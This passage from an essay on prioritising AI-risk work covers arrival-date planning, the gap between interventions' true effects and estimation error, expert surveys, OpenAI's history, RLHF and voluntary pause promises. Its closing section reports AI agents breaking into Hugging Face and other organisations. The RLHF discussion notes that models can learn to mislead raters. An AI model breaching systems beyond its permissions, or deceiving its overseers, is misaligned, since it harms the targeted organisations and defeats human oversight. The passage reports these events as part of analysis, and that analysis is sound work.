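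Taylor and MacAskill have little confidence in their numbers. They had expected later futures to be the most valuable, because early arrival seemed so chaotic, but changed their minds when they saw how much China's growing chance of a decisive advantage mattered. They warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily lead them to put early arrival first. They also worked closely together and borrowed arguments from each other, so their agreement on which date comes first is a rather modest result. They do stand by including the value of a future without takeover in the comparison, and I think they are right.

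### Who should prepare for which date

Forethought advises people who offer their own labour and people who offer money to focus on different arrival dates. Researchers and policymakers who already know the field can start at once, and if advanced AI arrives early, skilled people will be scarcer than funds. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that such people could remove at least 30% to 50% more takeover risk in the 2027 scenario, enough to prefer it. Forethought steers funders towards dates around 2035, because new organisations need time to hire and train staff, which makes it hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in two years. With a later date, funders can build up gradually and may get an extended period in which they can pay for AI systems to do research, which need no recruiting and can be run in any number.

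For trajectory impact, it tentatively recommends focusing on the 2045 scenario. Improving the future matters only if people avoid takeover. If their chance of avoiding it were 60% in the 2027 scenario and 80% in the 2045 one (both figures are invented), the same improvement would be worth a third more in 2045. It is less clear that people could achieve the same improvement. They would understand the problem better by then, but they would probably have less influence over whoever was building AI, especially if that was a government or a Chinese company.

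That advice fits poorly with one of the note's examples of trajectory work, preventing coups that use AI. A permanent dictatorship is an existential catastrophe, so this work also belongs in a ranking by existential risk. On Taylor's figures, the chance of an American coup is 85% × 22%, or about 19%, in the 2027 scenario and 35% × 7%, or about 2.5%, in the 2045 scenario. A safeguard that halved this chance would remove more than nine percentage points of risk at the early date and just over one at the late date. The work could still reduce risk more at the late date if safeguards were far harder to introduce in a hurry, but a somewhat lower risk of AI takeover wouldn't be enough.

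### Planning for many dates at once

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord advises planning around uncertainty instead of choosing a date, because well-informed people disagree widely and most of them are individually unsure. Ord's median is 2038, with an 80% range from three to a hundred years away. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting advanced AI early, spreads his probability over many years. By Ord's reading, Kokotajlo gives a 28% chance to the current American presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability.

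Ord wants governments and academics to do more to prepare for transformative AI arriving early, but he suspects that people already working on AI risk may be neglecting slow projects. A book, for example, takes about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance that transformative AI arrives within that time at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be their best option about half the time after they account for early arrival.

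The 80% assumes that a book would matter equally whenever AI arrived. If effort counted three times as much in the early scenarios, missing them would cost the book 43% of its value instead of 20%. Levin proposes a way to include this. He starts with Greenblatt's rough view of when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out, then multiplies each period by a guess at leverage:

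| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage multiplier | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Levin reads Greenblatt as giving a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI research by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. Greenblatt's dates for important decisions are later, because people will also have to decide what to do with such systems after they exist.

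Levin applies the weights to someone considering a master's degree in public policy. She would study in 2027 and 2028, then be 40% more effective each year until 2036. If we count only Greenblatt's shares and treat all the time before 2029 as lost to study, skipping the degree scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 and taking it scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. If the period before 2029 is counted three times, skipping the degree scores 3 × 15 + 25 + 20 = 90 and taking it still scores 63.

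Levin says the multipliers may be totally wrong, since he adapted them from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey at Coefficient Giving, the funder that published his essay. His conclusion would hold even if the error were large, because skipping the degree is the better choice whenever the early multiplier exceeds 1.2. Dividing that multiplier by MacAskill's 1.54, to allow for the greater value of medium-term futures, would still leave about 1.9. A different career decision could have a break-even point much closer to 3.

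Greenblatt also favours early dates because work aimed at them should remain useful if AI arrives late. Forethought partly agrees, since researchers who gather to work on urgent problems can move to others later. Delaney adds that switching from short-term to long-term plans is easier than the reverse. How much this helps depends on the share of the work that carries over. Suppose AI has a 25% chance of arriving early. A late-focused project is worth 0.2 units if AI arrives early and 1 unit if it arrives late, so its expected value is 0.8 units. An early-focused project is worth 2 units if AI arrives early, so it has the higher expected value if it is worth more than 0.4 units when AI arrives late.

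Some work aimed at early arrival could do more harm than good if AI arrives late. A commenter in *Whether you have a 5-10 year timeline or a 15-20 year timeline* worries about "plays for variance", risky moves that make sense only if AI is about to arrive and that do more harm in slower scenarios than good in fast ones. Ord mentions a milder case, in which people warn of imminent transformation, nothing happens for years, and nobody listens to them afterwards. Some work that is most useful if AI arrives late, such as building a safety community in China, takes so long that someone has to start it early.

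Holly Elmore, who leads the protest group PauseAI US, thinks attention to arrival dates is mostly a distraction. In *Enough about AI timelines* she argues that an intervention is probably too fragile to be worth working on if every small change in the forecasts matters to it. Her own cause, an indefinite pause on building more advanced models, doesn't depend on a precise date. Her test is fair for choosing between similar options, but it would also rule out some valuable work, such as urgent plans that use only the safety techniques available today.

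Funders who share a correct forecast can still leave useful projects unfunded. TsviBT describes funders who all believe that AI will probably arrive within ten years, and who each pay for the few projects at the top of their list. Each choice looks sensible, but no one funds a project that would help in thirty years, because it never reaches the top of any list. Researchers notice and stop proposing such projects, so the funders see no good ones and don't realize that any are missing. To avoid this, funders would have to look at what the others are paying for and rank the next grant by what it adds.

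## How large are the differences between interventions, compared with the errors in estimating them?

How well a funder can rank projects by the amount of risk they would remove depends on how widely the projects' true effects vary and how wrong the estimates of those effects tend to be. If the best project does a hundred times as much good as a typical one, even crude estimates should identify it, but if it does only 20% more, the errors will probably hide the difference.

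### The case for large gaps

Nobody has measured what any project does to existential risk, so the evidence for large gaps comes from other fields. In 2013 Ord reviewed World Bank data on about 100 ways of improving health in poor countries. The best saved around 10,000 times as many years of healthy life per dollar as the worst, and around 50 times as many as the median. The top fifth would have produced about 80% of the total benefit. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, because a few extreme cases account for most of the total.

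80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023) finds a similar pattern in other fields:

| Field | Top 2.5% compared with the median | Top 2.5% compared with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Health in poor countries | 52 times | 11 times |
| Public health in Britain | 120 times | 15 times |
| American social policy (beneficial policies only) | 68 times | 16 times |
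| Education in poor countries | 220 times | 20 times |
| Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | 18 times | 8 times |

The last column is more useful to a funder, because someone who picked projects at random would get the mean on average.

We should expect heavy tails when an effect is the product of several factors. A safety project's effect might depend on how much of the risk it addresses, how likely it is to work and how likely AI companies are to use the results. If one project scores five times as high as another on all three factors, its effect is 125 times as large.

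Harmful effects can also have a heavy tail. About 19% of the roughly 370 American policies left people worse off, and a few of those did far more damage than the rest. A funder who backs unusual AI projects hoping to find an extremely good one may therefore also be more likely to fund an extremely bad one.

### Why the true gaps are probably smaller

Some of the measured spread is due to luck. If 1,000 people buy lottery tickets, one ticket turns out to be worth far more than the others, but nobody could have ranked them before the draw.

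Some of the measured difference between interventions is also error. In the World Bank data, deworming saved 333 years of healthy life per $1,000 and mosquito nets saved 90. By 2022 the charity evaluator GiveWell had much lower estimates. 80,000 Hours converts GiveWell's figure for nets to about 6 years per $1,000, a 15-fold fall, and reports that GiveWell considered deworming about equally cost-effective. That implies a fall of about 55-fold for deworming, though 80,000 Hours describes it as tenfold. Deworming no longer has its nearly fourfold lead over nets, but both are still among the best options in global health.

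After allowing for such errors, 80,000 Hours guesses that the top 2.5% of measurable interventions in a field are 3 to 10 times as good as the mean. Including work that nobody can measure in advance, such as research and lobbying, might widen the gap by another factor of 2 to 10. Most work on existential risk can't be measured in advance, so the gaps between interventions could be larger than in health, but the errors in estimating them are surely larger too.

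Side effects narrow the gaps further. Suppose one project does 100 units of good directly and another does 1, and each also does 5 units indirectly, for instance by training people who go on to other useful work. The ratio falls from 100:1 to 105:6, or 17.5:1. In *Why charities usually don't differ astronomically in expected cost-effectiveness* (2014), Tomasik gives a similar example in which three side effects, one of them harmful, reduce the ratio from 1,000:1 to 147:1.

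An equal side effect can't change which project is better, but it can change whether the weaker one is worth doing at all. If each project did 5 units of indirect harm instead, the totals would be 95 and −4. (Side effects that nobody can foresee raise a separate problem.)

Tomasik also points out that people move between causes. If 5% of the people who join a useless cause later move to an excellent one, recruiting for the excellent cause is about 20 times as valuable as recruiting for the useless one, not infinitely more valuable. Excellent projects tend to attract other donors, which reduces what one more donation achieves. He suspects that many charities differ in expected value by at most a factor of 10 to 100, and charities within one field by less than a factor of about 5.

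Problems may also differ less than they seem to in tractability, or how easy they are to make progress on. Suppose that doubling the resources spent on a typical problem solves a tenth of it, and that each further doubling has about the same effect. A problem that is ten times less tractable would then need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, before a tenth of it was solved. A problem that is ten times more tractable would be completely solved by a single doubling. Few problems that people seriously work on fall outside this range, so tractability should rarely vary by more than 100 times. This reasoning assumes the same logarithmic returns as Cotton-Barratt's model, and it fails when nobody has a plan for solving the problem. Doubling the money spent on teleportation would achieve nothing, and some pessimists think alignment is in a similar position. Even when tractability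 varies this little, problems can still differ enormously in size and in how much money they already receive.

80,000 Hours and Tomasik start from opposite intuitions, but their guesses about gaps within a field are fairly close. Neither studied existential risk. If the best AI safety projects are five times as good as typical ones, funding the best does as much good as raising five times the money for typical ones, but estimates of how good a project is could easily be wrong by a factor of five.

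### When errors hide the gap

Suppose a funder estimates that project A would cut existential risk by 0.10 percentage points and project B by 0.05. Each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so the true value lies within 0.2 points of the estimate about two-thirds of the time. The chance that A is better depends on the gap between the estimates divided by the standard deviation of the error in that gap. If the errors are independent, that standard deviation is 0.2 × √2 ≈ 0.28 points, and the chance that A is better is only 57%.

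| Estimated cuts in risk | Relationship between the errors | Chance that the order is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.05 | Independent | 57% |
| 0.10 and 0.05 | Correlation of 0.8 | 65% |
| 0.10 and 0.05 | Correlation of 0.95 | 79% |
| 1.00 and 0.05 | Independent | Over 99.9% |

Positively correlated errors distort the ranking less because they partly cancel. If the funder has overestimated both projects by 0.3 points, the estimated gap between them is still correct. With a correlation of r, the standard deviation of the error in the gap is 0.2 × √(2 − 2r), which falls to zero as r approaches 1.

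Estimates for different AI projects often depend on the same guess about how dangerous AI is, so they share many errors. Suppose project A removes 2% of the total risk and project B removes 1%. If the total risk is 10%, A removes 0.2 percentage points and B removes 0.1. If it is 50%, they remove 1.0 and 0.5. Each project's estimated effect differs by a factor of five between the two cases, but A removes twice as much risk as B in both.

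We can be more certain of how two interventions rank than of whether they lower risk. On the funder's estimates, A has a 69% chance of lowering risk and, with a correlation of 0.95, a 79% chance of being better than B.

The errors in two estimates can also be negatively correlated. If A helps mainly when AI arrives early and B mainly when it arrives late, overestimating the chance of early arrival makes A look better than it is and B look worse. With a correlation of −0.8, the chance of ranking the two correctly drops to 55%. Rankings should therefore be more reliable among similar projects, such as two methods for detecting deception in the same models, than between projects whose value depends on different views of the future.

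A funder who has to choose today should still pick A, even with only a 57% chance that it is the better project. If the funder could learn both true effects before choosing, the expected reduction in risk would rise from 0.10 points to about 0.19, assuming independent errors. When estimates are this poor, improving them can add nearly as much to the expected reduction as funding A does.

### Why the top project usually disappoints

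When many projects are ranked, the highest estimate is probably too high, even if the estimates are right on average, because an error in a project's favor helps it reach the top. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options are all truly worth zero and each estimate has a standard error of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. According to a correction Smith and Winkler published in 2007, if each option is better than the next by one standard error, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the chance of picking the best option is 73%. If the gaps are three standard errors, these figures are 0.07 and 98%. The expected disappointment grows with the number of options,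 and with 30 equally good ones the highest estimate is on average about two standard errors too high.

The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards a prior, meaning what we would have expected of such a project before studying it:

adjusted estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior, where w = t² ÷ (t² + e²)

Here t is the standard deviation of true effects among similar projects, and e is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. The larger e is, the less weight the estimate gets.

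Suppose similar projects cut risk by 0.02 points on average, with t = 0.1. For A and B, e is 0.2, so w is 0.01 ÷ 0.05 = 0.2. Their adjusted estimates are 0.036 and 0.026. The order is the same, but the chance that it is right falls from 57% to 53%. For the estimates of 1.00 and 0.05, that chance falls from almost 100% to 93%.

Shrinking the estimates can also change their order. Project C has the same estimate as B, 0.05, but much better evidence, so its error is only 0.05. Then w is 0.8 and its adjusted estimate is 0.044, which puts it above A. This effect justifies some preference for well-grounded work. GiveWell (2011) argued that any method that relies on rough estimates of expected value without favouring better-grounded ones is flawed, though it thought the proper adjustment was usually too difficult to put into a formula.

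The ranking depends on t, which is hard to know. If true effects vary more widely, with t = 0.4, A's adjusted estimate is 0.084 and C's is just under 0.05, so A is first again. Two people who agree on every estimate and every error can therefore rank A and C differently if they disagree about how much projects of this kind vary. If the distribution of true effects has a heavy tail, with a few enormously effective projects, a very high estimate is more believable and needs less shrinking than a normal distribution implies.

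Companies that test changes to their websites also face the winner's curse, as Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) note in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*. But a company can learn from its past experiments how much the true effects of such changes vary. Nobody has such a record for existential risk, so how much the true effects of interventions vary is a matter of judgement.

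### Attempts to put numbers on AI safety projects

The most informative published attempt is a small study, *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022). Sempere asked six researchers to value nine grants from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. They first compared grants in pairs. Then they compared each grant with a reference grant, and the reference grants with a year of work by Paul Christiano. After seeing their two sets of answers side by side, most made a best guess, discussed the grants for an hour and estimated again.

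The two methods often gave incompatible answers. In many cases, the same person's two 90% intervals for a grant did not overlap. Most of the researchers thought that one grant accounted for most of the total value and that several were close to worthless, which is consistent with a heavy-tailed distribution. They disagreed about whether some grants had done harm.

Sempere found that the final estimates agreed fairly well, but his test was lenient. For one grant, on a scale where all nine grants together were worth about 100, the intervals included 48 to 90, −16 to 54 and 0.1 to 1,000. These overlap, but the second includes possible harm and the third spans a factor of 10,000. The participants were also people whose judgement Sempere trusted, and they had read the same briefing and talked to one another. He notes that a separate group would have to repeat the exercise to show whether they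 had converged on the truth.

Sempere also tried to estimate directly how one grant, for AI governance research at Oxford, would affect existential risk. He did this by multiplying estimates for the steps through which the grant might work. He guessed a 12% chance of artificial general intelligence before 2030, a 30% chance that it would then be built in Britain and a 90% chance that DeepMind would build it. He also guessed that the grant would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. He reports a reduction in risk of 0.081 percentage points using single numbers and 0.52 points using ranges.

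Neither figure follows from his inputs. Multiplying 0.12, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.05 gives 0.16 percentage points, but he also multiplies by the initial 50%, which halves the result. The averages of his ranges multiply to about 0.05 points, so 0.52 looks like a misplaced decimal point. Using ranges therefore lowers the estimate about threefold instead of raising it sixfold. Sempere prefers this method for important decisions because readers can scrutinize its parts. These errors are evidence for his view, since a reader can find them but couldn't check a gut feeling that the grant was worth 71% of the total.

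Other models estimate how much research an intervention produces instead of how much it reduces risk. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* uses models built for the Center for AI Safety to compare a fellowship, an undergraduate course, a student group and research stipends by the "quality-adjusted research years" they produce. This avoids having to estimate how much risk a year of research removes, which is a large uncertainty shared by all the programmes. But the results can't rank the programmes by their effect on risk if one produces researchers who do safer or more useful work than another. The quality adjustment is also hard to check. A reader of the post found that every ability setting in the published code was equal to one, and asked where to find an assumption that scientists were ten times as able as the average PhD graduate.

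Changing a single input can greatly change the estimated value of an intervention. In *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), a first-year university student estimates that one more junior safety researcher does as much good as donating about $5 million a year to GiveWell's charities. The student's calculator multiplies the chance of an AI catastrophe by the share of that risk that research removes, the newcomer's share of that research, the chance that nobody equally good would have taken the job, and the number of lives at stake. The student set the chance of catastrophe at 0.75% and attributed this figure to Samotsvety, a forecasting group, but one of its members replied that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%. Using 25% and leaving the other inputs unchanged would make the result about 33 times as large.

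The mistake greatly affects a comparison between safety research and malaria nets, but it matters much less for a choice between two safety jobs, because it multiplies the value of both by the same factor. The student found no empirical basis for the assumption that each doubling of research removes 5% of the risk, but this assumption also largely cancels out if both jobs contribute to the same research.

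A commenter objected that the model leaves out the possibility that safety research does harm, for instance by making AI easier to sell. In reply, the student suggested giving research a 90% chance of cutting risk by 10% per doubling and a 10% chance of raising it by as much, which averages to a cut of 8%. But the chance of harm differs from job to job, so it would not cancel out when jobs are compared. Someone who put it at 10% for theoretical work and 50% for work on commercial models would expect an 8% cut per doubling from the first and no cut from the second, which would make the second worth nothing however many lives were at stake.

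## Do specialists agree on a ranking, and how have past judgements held up?

In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, wrote that experienced people in the field agreed on very little. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with them, and they didn't agree on which would do more good than harm, or on whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer. He suspected that they agreed even less than they had a few years earlier, perhaps because newcomers had brought more views.

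Despite the lack of agreement, Open Philanthropy funded research into which goals to pursue, training and recruitment, and the few goals it had come to consider clearly worthwhile, such as certain kinds of alignment research. Muehlhauser didn't think funders had to wait for agreement, though he took its absence as a sign that the questions were hard to settle with evidence. His account predates ChatGPT and any systematic survey of these opinions, so it is now mostly of historical interest.

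### Which goals would specialists fund?

Open Philanthropy commissioned Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023), which started from the lack of strategic clarity that Muehlhauser had described. In late 2022, Rethink Priorities sent questions to 229 people who knew the field, and 107 replied. Respondents rated 53 "intermediate goals", which are more specific than "reduce the risk from AI" but less specific than a particular project. A comparable goal in global health would be a cheaper malaria vaccine.

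Rethink Priorities asks readers to follow a policy on sharing the detailed results of the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. One of the researchers explained in the survey's forum discussion that they had later opened the results to anyone with the link, partly because their view of the risks and benefits had changed, but that the policy still applied. Michael Aird, who helped run the survey, described the main findings publicly in a 2023 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*.

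Respondents rated how excited or worried they would be if Open Philanthropy spent $5 million a year on a goal for at least five years. The scale ran from −3 to 3, so they could indicate that they expected a goal to do harm. The most popular goals included better security and monitoring of the world's largest computing clusters, more government spending on security features in AI chips, and convincing staff at leading companies that advanced AI poses grave risks. Respondents also liked better coordination between those companies and a lower chance of war between great powers. They disliked more British or American government spending on general AI research, as Aird and his colleagues had expected. Most of the unpopular goals either seemed irrelevant to existential risk or would have sped up AI.

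So by late 2022 specialists had reached some agreement about direction, at least on average. Aird didn't give the average rating of each goal, but he recalled that the standard deviation of the ratings was about 1.3 points. If a goal had an average rating of 1 ("a little excited") and its ratings were roughly normally distributed, about one respondent in eight would have rated it negatively and more than a fifth would have been neutral. A funder who followed the average would then be backing a goal that a fair number of specialists thought harmful.

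Respondents also rated how likely they were to change their minds after more research or debate, and on average their answers were near the middle of the scale. Aird took this as a reason for more research on the goals that divided people or left them unsure.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from different ideas of how humanity might succeed, which Aird calls "theories of victory". In one, an international body monitors AI development and enforces limits, and in another, the United States and its allies prevent unsafe development. The American controls on chip exports to China in October 2022 probably helped the American plan by keeping more AI development in the West, but they may have damaged the international plan by raising tension with China. People who agree on every effect of the controls could still disagree about whether to support them, because they expect different plans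 to matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the controls made the American plan 4 percentage points more likely to succeed and the international plan 3 points less likely. Someone who thinks each plan is equally likely to be the one that matters expects a net gain of half a point, while someone who gives the international plan a 70% chance of being the one that matters expects a net loss of 0.9 points.

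The ratings also depend on who would do the work. Aird thinks respondents treated Open Philanthropy as a fairly sensible funder and would worry about many of the same goals if other people pursued them. He also thinks that pursuing any goal on the list, including the popular ones, could plausibly do serious harm.

The survey left out most work on building up the field, partly because its value seemed too obvious to ask about. Aird still considers such work fairly robustly good, with the obvious exception that community building helped bring in Sam Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed just after most people had answered the survey, so they had rated the goals without knowing how badly it could go to rely on a few well-meaning people gaining great influence.

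With 107 replies and a standard deviation of 1.3, the average rating of a goal has a standard error of about 0.13. The survey could therefore reliably detect differences of roughly a third of a point between specialists' average ratings of two goals, but it didn't test whether those ratings were correct.

### Agreement about good practice

A few months later, another group of specialists seemed to agree on almost everything they were asked. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 50 statements about what companies building artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do, and 51 replied. The average agreement score across all the statements was 1.39 on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, 85% of respondents agreed with a statement and fewer than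 5% disagreed.

Seven practices each had 98% agreement, including testing models for dangerous capabilities, letting outsiders audit them and assessing risks before release. The only practice without majority support was telling other companies before releasing a powerful model, which 42% agreed with and 13% disagreed with. Respondents who worked at the companies agreed more strongly than academics did.

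*New Survey*, a summary by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, lists Muehlhauser, Ord and Shulman among the respondents. Ord and Shulman appear earlier in this debate on different sides of several questions. The survey asked something much easier than those questions, so their participation doesn't mean that they had settled their differences by 2023.

Survey respondents can agree that a company should do something if they think doing it is better than not doing it. Suppose someone believes that hiring outsiders to attack a model before release would cut existential risk by 1 percentage point, and that appointing a chief risk officer would cut it by 0.01 points. They can strongly agree that a company should do both, even though they think the first is a hundred times as effective. Respondents also didn't have to choose between practices, so they could support all 50 without saying which to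 drop if a company had time for only ten.

The wording also made disagreement harder. The statements recommend "appropriate" safety restrictions, "adequate" protection against espionage and a pause if "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities appear. People can agree with all of these and still dispute how much protection is adequate and which capabilities are dangerous enough to justify a pause. The median respondent also finished in 11 minutes, or about 15 seconds a statement, whereas Aird thinks people spent several hours on the Rethink Priorities survey.

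The statements with the least support are more informative, because a high average was easy to reach. Notifying other companies had the least support, followed by avoiding large jumps in capability and letting rival companies examine a model before release. All three would restrict a company or expose it to its competitors. Specialists agreed most about checks that a company can carry out without changing its competitive position.

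### Ranking research areas

The most detailed attempt to rank protective work since then covers technical research. For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas, and 53 replied. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with two statements about each area. The first, "importance", was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. The second, "tractability", was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied the two averages to score how promising each area was.

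| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
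| Testing hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

This order is fragile. If one of the three people who rated the top area 5 for importance had rated it 4, its score would have been 19.83, putting it third. O'Brien and colleagues warn that the results are only a rough guide. They also describe their 15 most promising areas as those that averaged at least 4 on both ratings, but two of the 15 averaged only 3.86 and 3.50 on tractability.

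Even with a larger sample, comparing two areas would partly mean comparing two groups of enthusiasts, because respondents chose the areas they knew, and O'Brien and colleagues had recruited many of them for their important papers on those areas. The ratings would also still hide large differences in effect, as they did in the survey of company practices.

The ranking also depends on the budget. Access control, which covers who can reach a model and how, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. Several other security problems seemed important but too big for a $10 million budget. A government with a billion dollars might sensibly rank them first.

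One respondent worried that forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked area, might help people build dangerous AI and so cancel its safety benefits. This is another example of the spillover problem, and it shows that raters weren't unanimous that work in even the top-ranked area would reduce risk overall.

Specialists agreed more about work to find problems than about work to solve them. Ratings varied least for five areas that all involved evaluation, monitoring or detection, and most for areas concerned with building safety mechanisms. This fits the earlier surveys, in which nearly everyone in the 2023 survey supported tests for dangerous capabilities, and several Rethink Priorities respondents proposed independent auditors when invited to suggest their own goals. Evaluation is the clearest example of work that specialists have repeatedly put near the top.

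None of these surveys repeats an earlier one's questions, so they can't show whether agreement has grown since 2021. Some later work doesn't aim at a ranking. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) questioned European policymakers, researchers and campaigners in two rounds about the tensions they saw in AI governance. Legislators can use a map of these tensions to see where experts disagree, but it doesn't show funders which measure would reduce risk most.

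Conditional forecasts come closer to a ranking, because they estimate the size of an effect. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked biology experts and skilled forecasters for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. With safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the median forecast fell to 0.4%. On these figures, the two measures together would remove over 90% of the added risk.

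A ranking needs answers like that, though this one concerns a much smaller catastrophe than extinction. Forecasters can also partly check their accuracy against past epidemics and tests of AI models. For a treaty or a new AI company, they have little evidence except how earlier efforts turned out.

### Founding a company to make AI safer

OpenAI is the most consequential of those efforts. Sam Altman and Elon Musk helped found it in 2015, partly because they feared what would happen if Google built advanced AI first. In an email to Musk that May, which later became public in a lawsuit, Altman wrote that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In its founding announcement, *Introducing OpenAI*, OpenAI promised to be a non-profit, free from the need to make money, and to strongly encourage its researchers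 to publish their work.

In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the blogger Scott Alexander warned that if AI was dangerous, publishing the methods would help careless developers as much as careful ones. Open Philanthropy nevertheless gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, which included a board seat, rather than from the money.

Several mechanisms that supporters relied on have since failed. OpenAI created a profit-seeking arm in 2019 because it needed far more money than donors would give. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it kept the model's design and training data secret. Its board was supposed to put the mission before profit. In mid-2023 Aird called the idea of non-profit control a step in the right direction because it might let OpenAI stop itself from doing something terrible, though he wasn't sure it would work. That November the board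 dismissed Altman, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

It is unclear whether founding OpenAI raised existential risk. OpenAI employed many safety researchers and let the public see what language models could do years before they were capable enough to threaten humanity. ChatGPT set off a race to release rival products, which probably brought dangerous AI closer. But Google's researchers had already invented the transformer, the design these models rely on, and Google had built its own chatbots. Without OpenAI, Google might have moved more slowly and carefully, but it might also have gained a long lead in secret, with no outside scrutiny.

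A historian could estimate how many years sooner chatbots arrived because of OpenAI. To judge the effect on existential risk, she would also have to know whether a slower race with one dominant company is safer than a faster one with several. Specialists disagreed about that in 2015 and still do. People who predicted that competition and money would weaken OpenAI's founding promises have been largely right. Nobody yet knows whether those who called the whole project harmful were right.

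### Training from human feedback

The dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback is narrower, because it concerns a technique rather than a company. In the basic method, people compare pairs of an AI system's outputs and choose the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict these preferences. The system then learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip without defining a good backflip in code. It took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. They hoped the method could also teach AI systems other goals that are easy to recognise but hard to specify.

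The method worked and made AI much more useful. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT later that year.

Christiano defended the research in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argued that researchers need a basic way of making models do what people want before they can study harder alignment problems. He also thought the method had sped up AI progress only slightly, because training models to imitate good examples worked almost as well. And the more valuable human feedback became, the more certain it was that someone would have used it anyway. Leaving models awkward to use might also have hidden their abilities for a while,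 making progress more sudden once someone learned how to bring them out.

Critics such as Oliver Habryka put much more weight on ChatGPT. They argue that human feedback turned a research tool into a product anyone could use, and that its success attracted billions of dollars, which sped up the whole field. Others doubt the safety benefit. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) points out that people make mistakes, that an AI system can learn to mislead them, and that the model that predicts their preferences may fail in unfamiliar situations.

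Both sides accept that the method made models more useful. They disagree mainly about how much later others would have produced something like ChatGPT without the early safety research. DeepMind and Anthropic had also trained chatbots with human feedback by the autumn of 2022, which seems to support Christiano. But researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind wrote the 2017 paper together, and one of them, Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic. All three companies' chatbots therefore draw partly on the same research, so their similar timing is weak evidence that someone else would have developed the method independently.

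If the delay would have been only a month or two, the spillover was small and Christiano's defence is strong. If it would have been two years, safety researchers lost a lot of time to prepare, though they would have lacked a good model to study during those years. A forecaster in 2017 could have seen that a method for making AI do what people want would be commercially valuable, and so predicted some spillover. But they could not have predicted from this alone whether the research would lower or raise existential risk, and people still disagree about that even knowing what happened.

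### Promises to pause

Schuett and colleagues place pausing the training of dangerous models 16th among the 50 practices in the 2023 survey. Supporters hoped that voluntary practices like this would spread and become binding. Schuett and colleagues describe a simple path in which companies try out different practices, the best of them inform industry standards, and governments turn the standards into law.

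In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Such a promise is most useful when it is hard to keep, for example when a rival is about to catch up. No one saw whether Anthropic would keep it in that situation, because the company dropped it in February 2026 (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

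The prediction that competition would wear down voluntary promises was right, but the conclusion that companies would therefore never pause proved wrong within six months. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company also held its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, and the company says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

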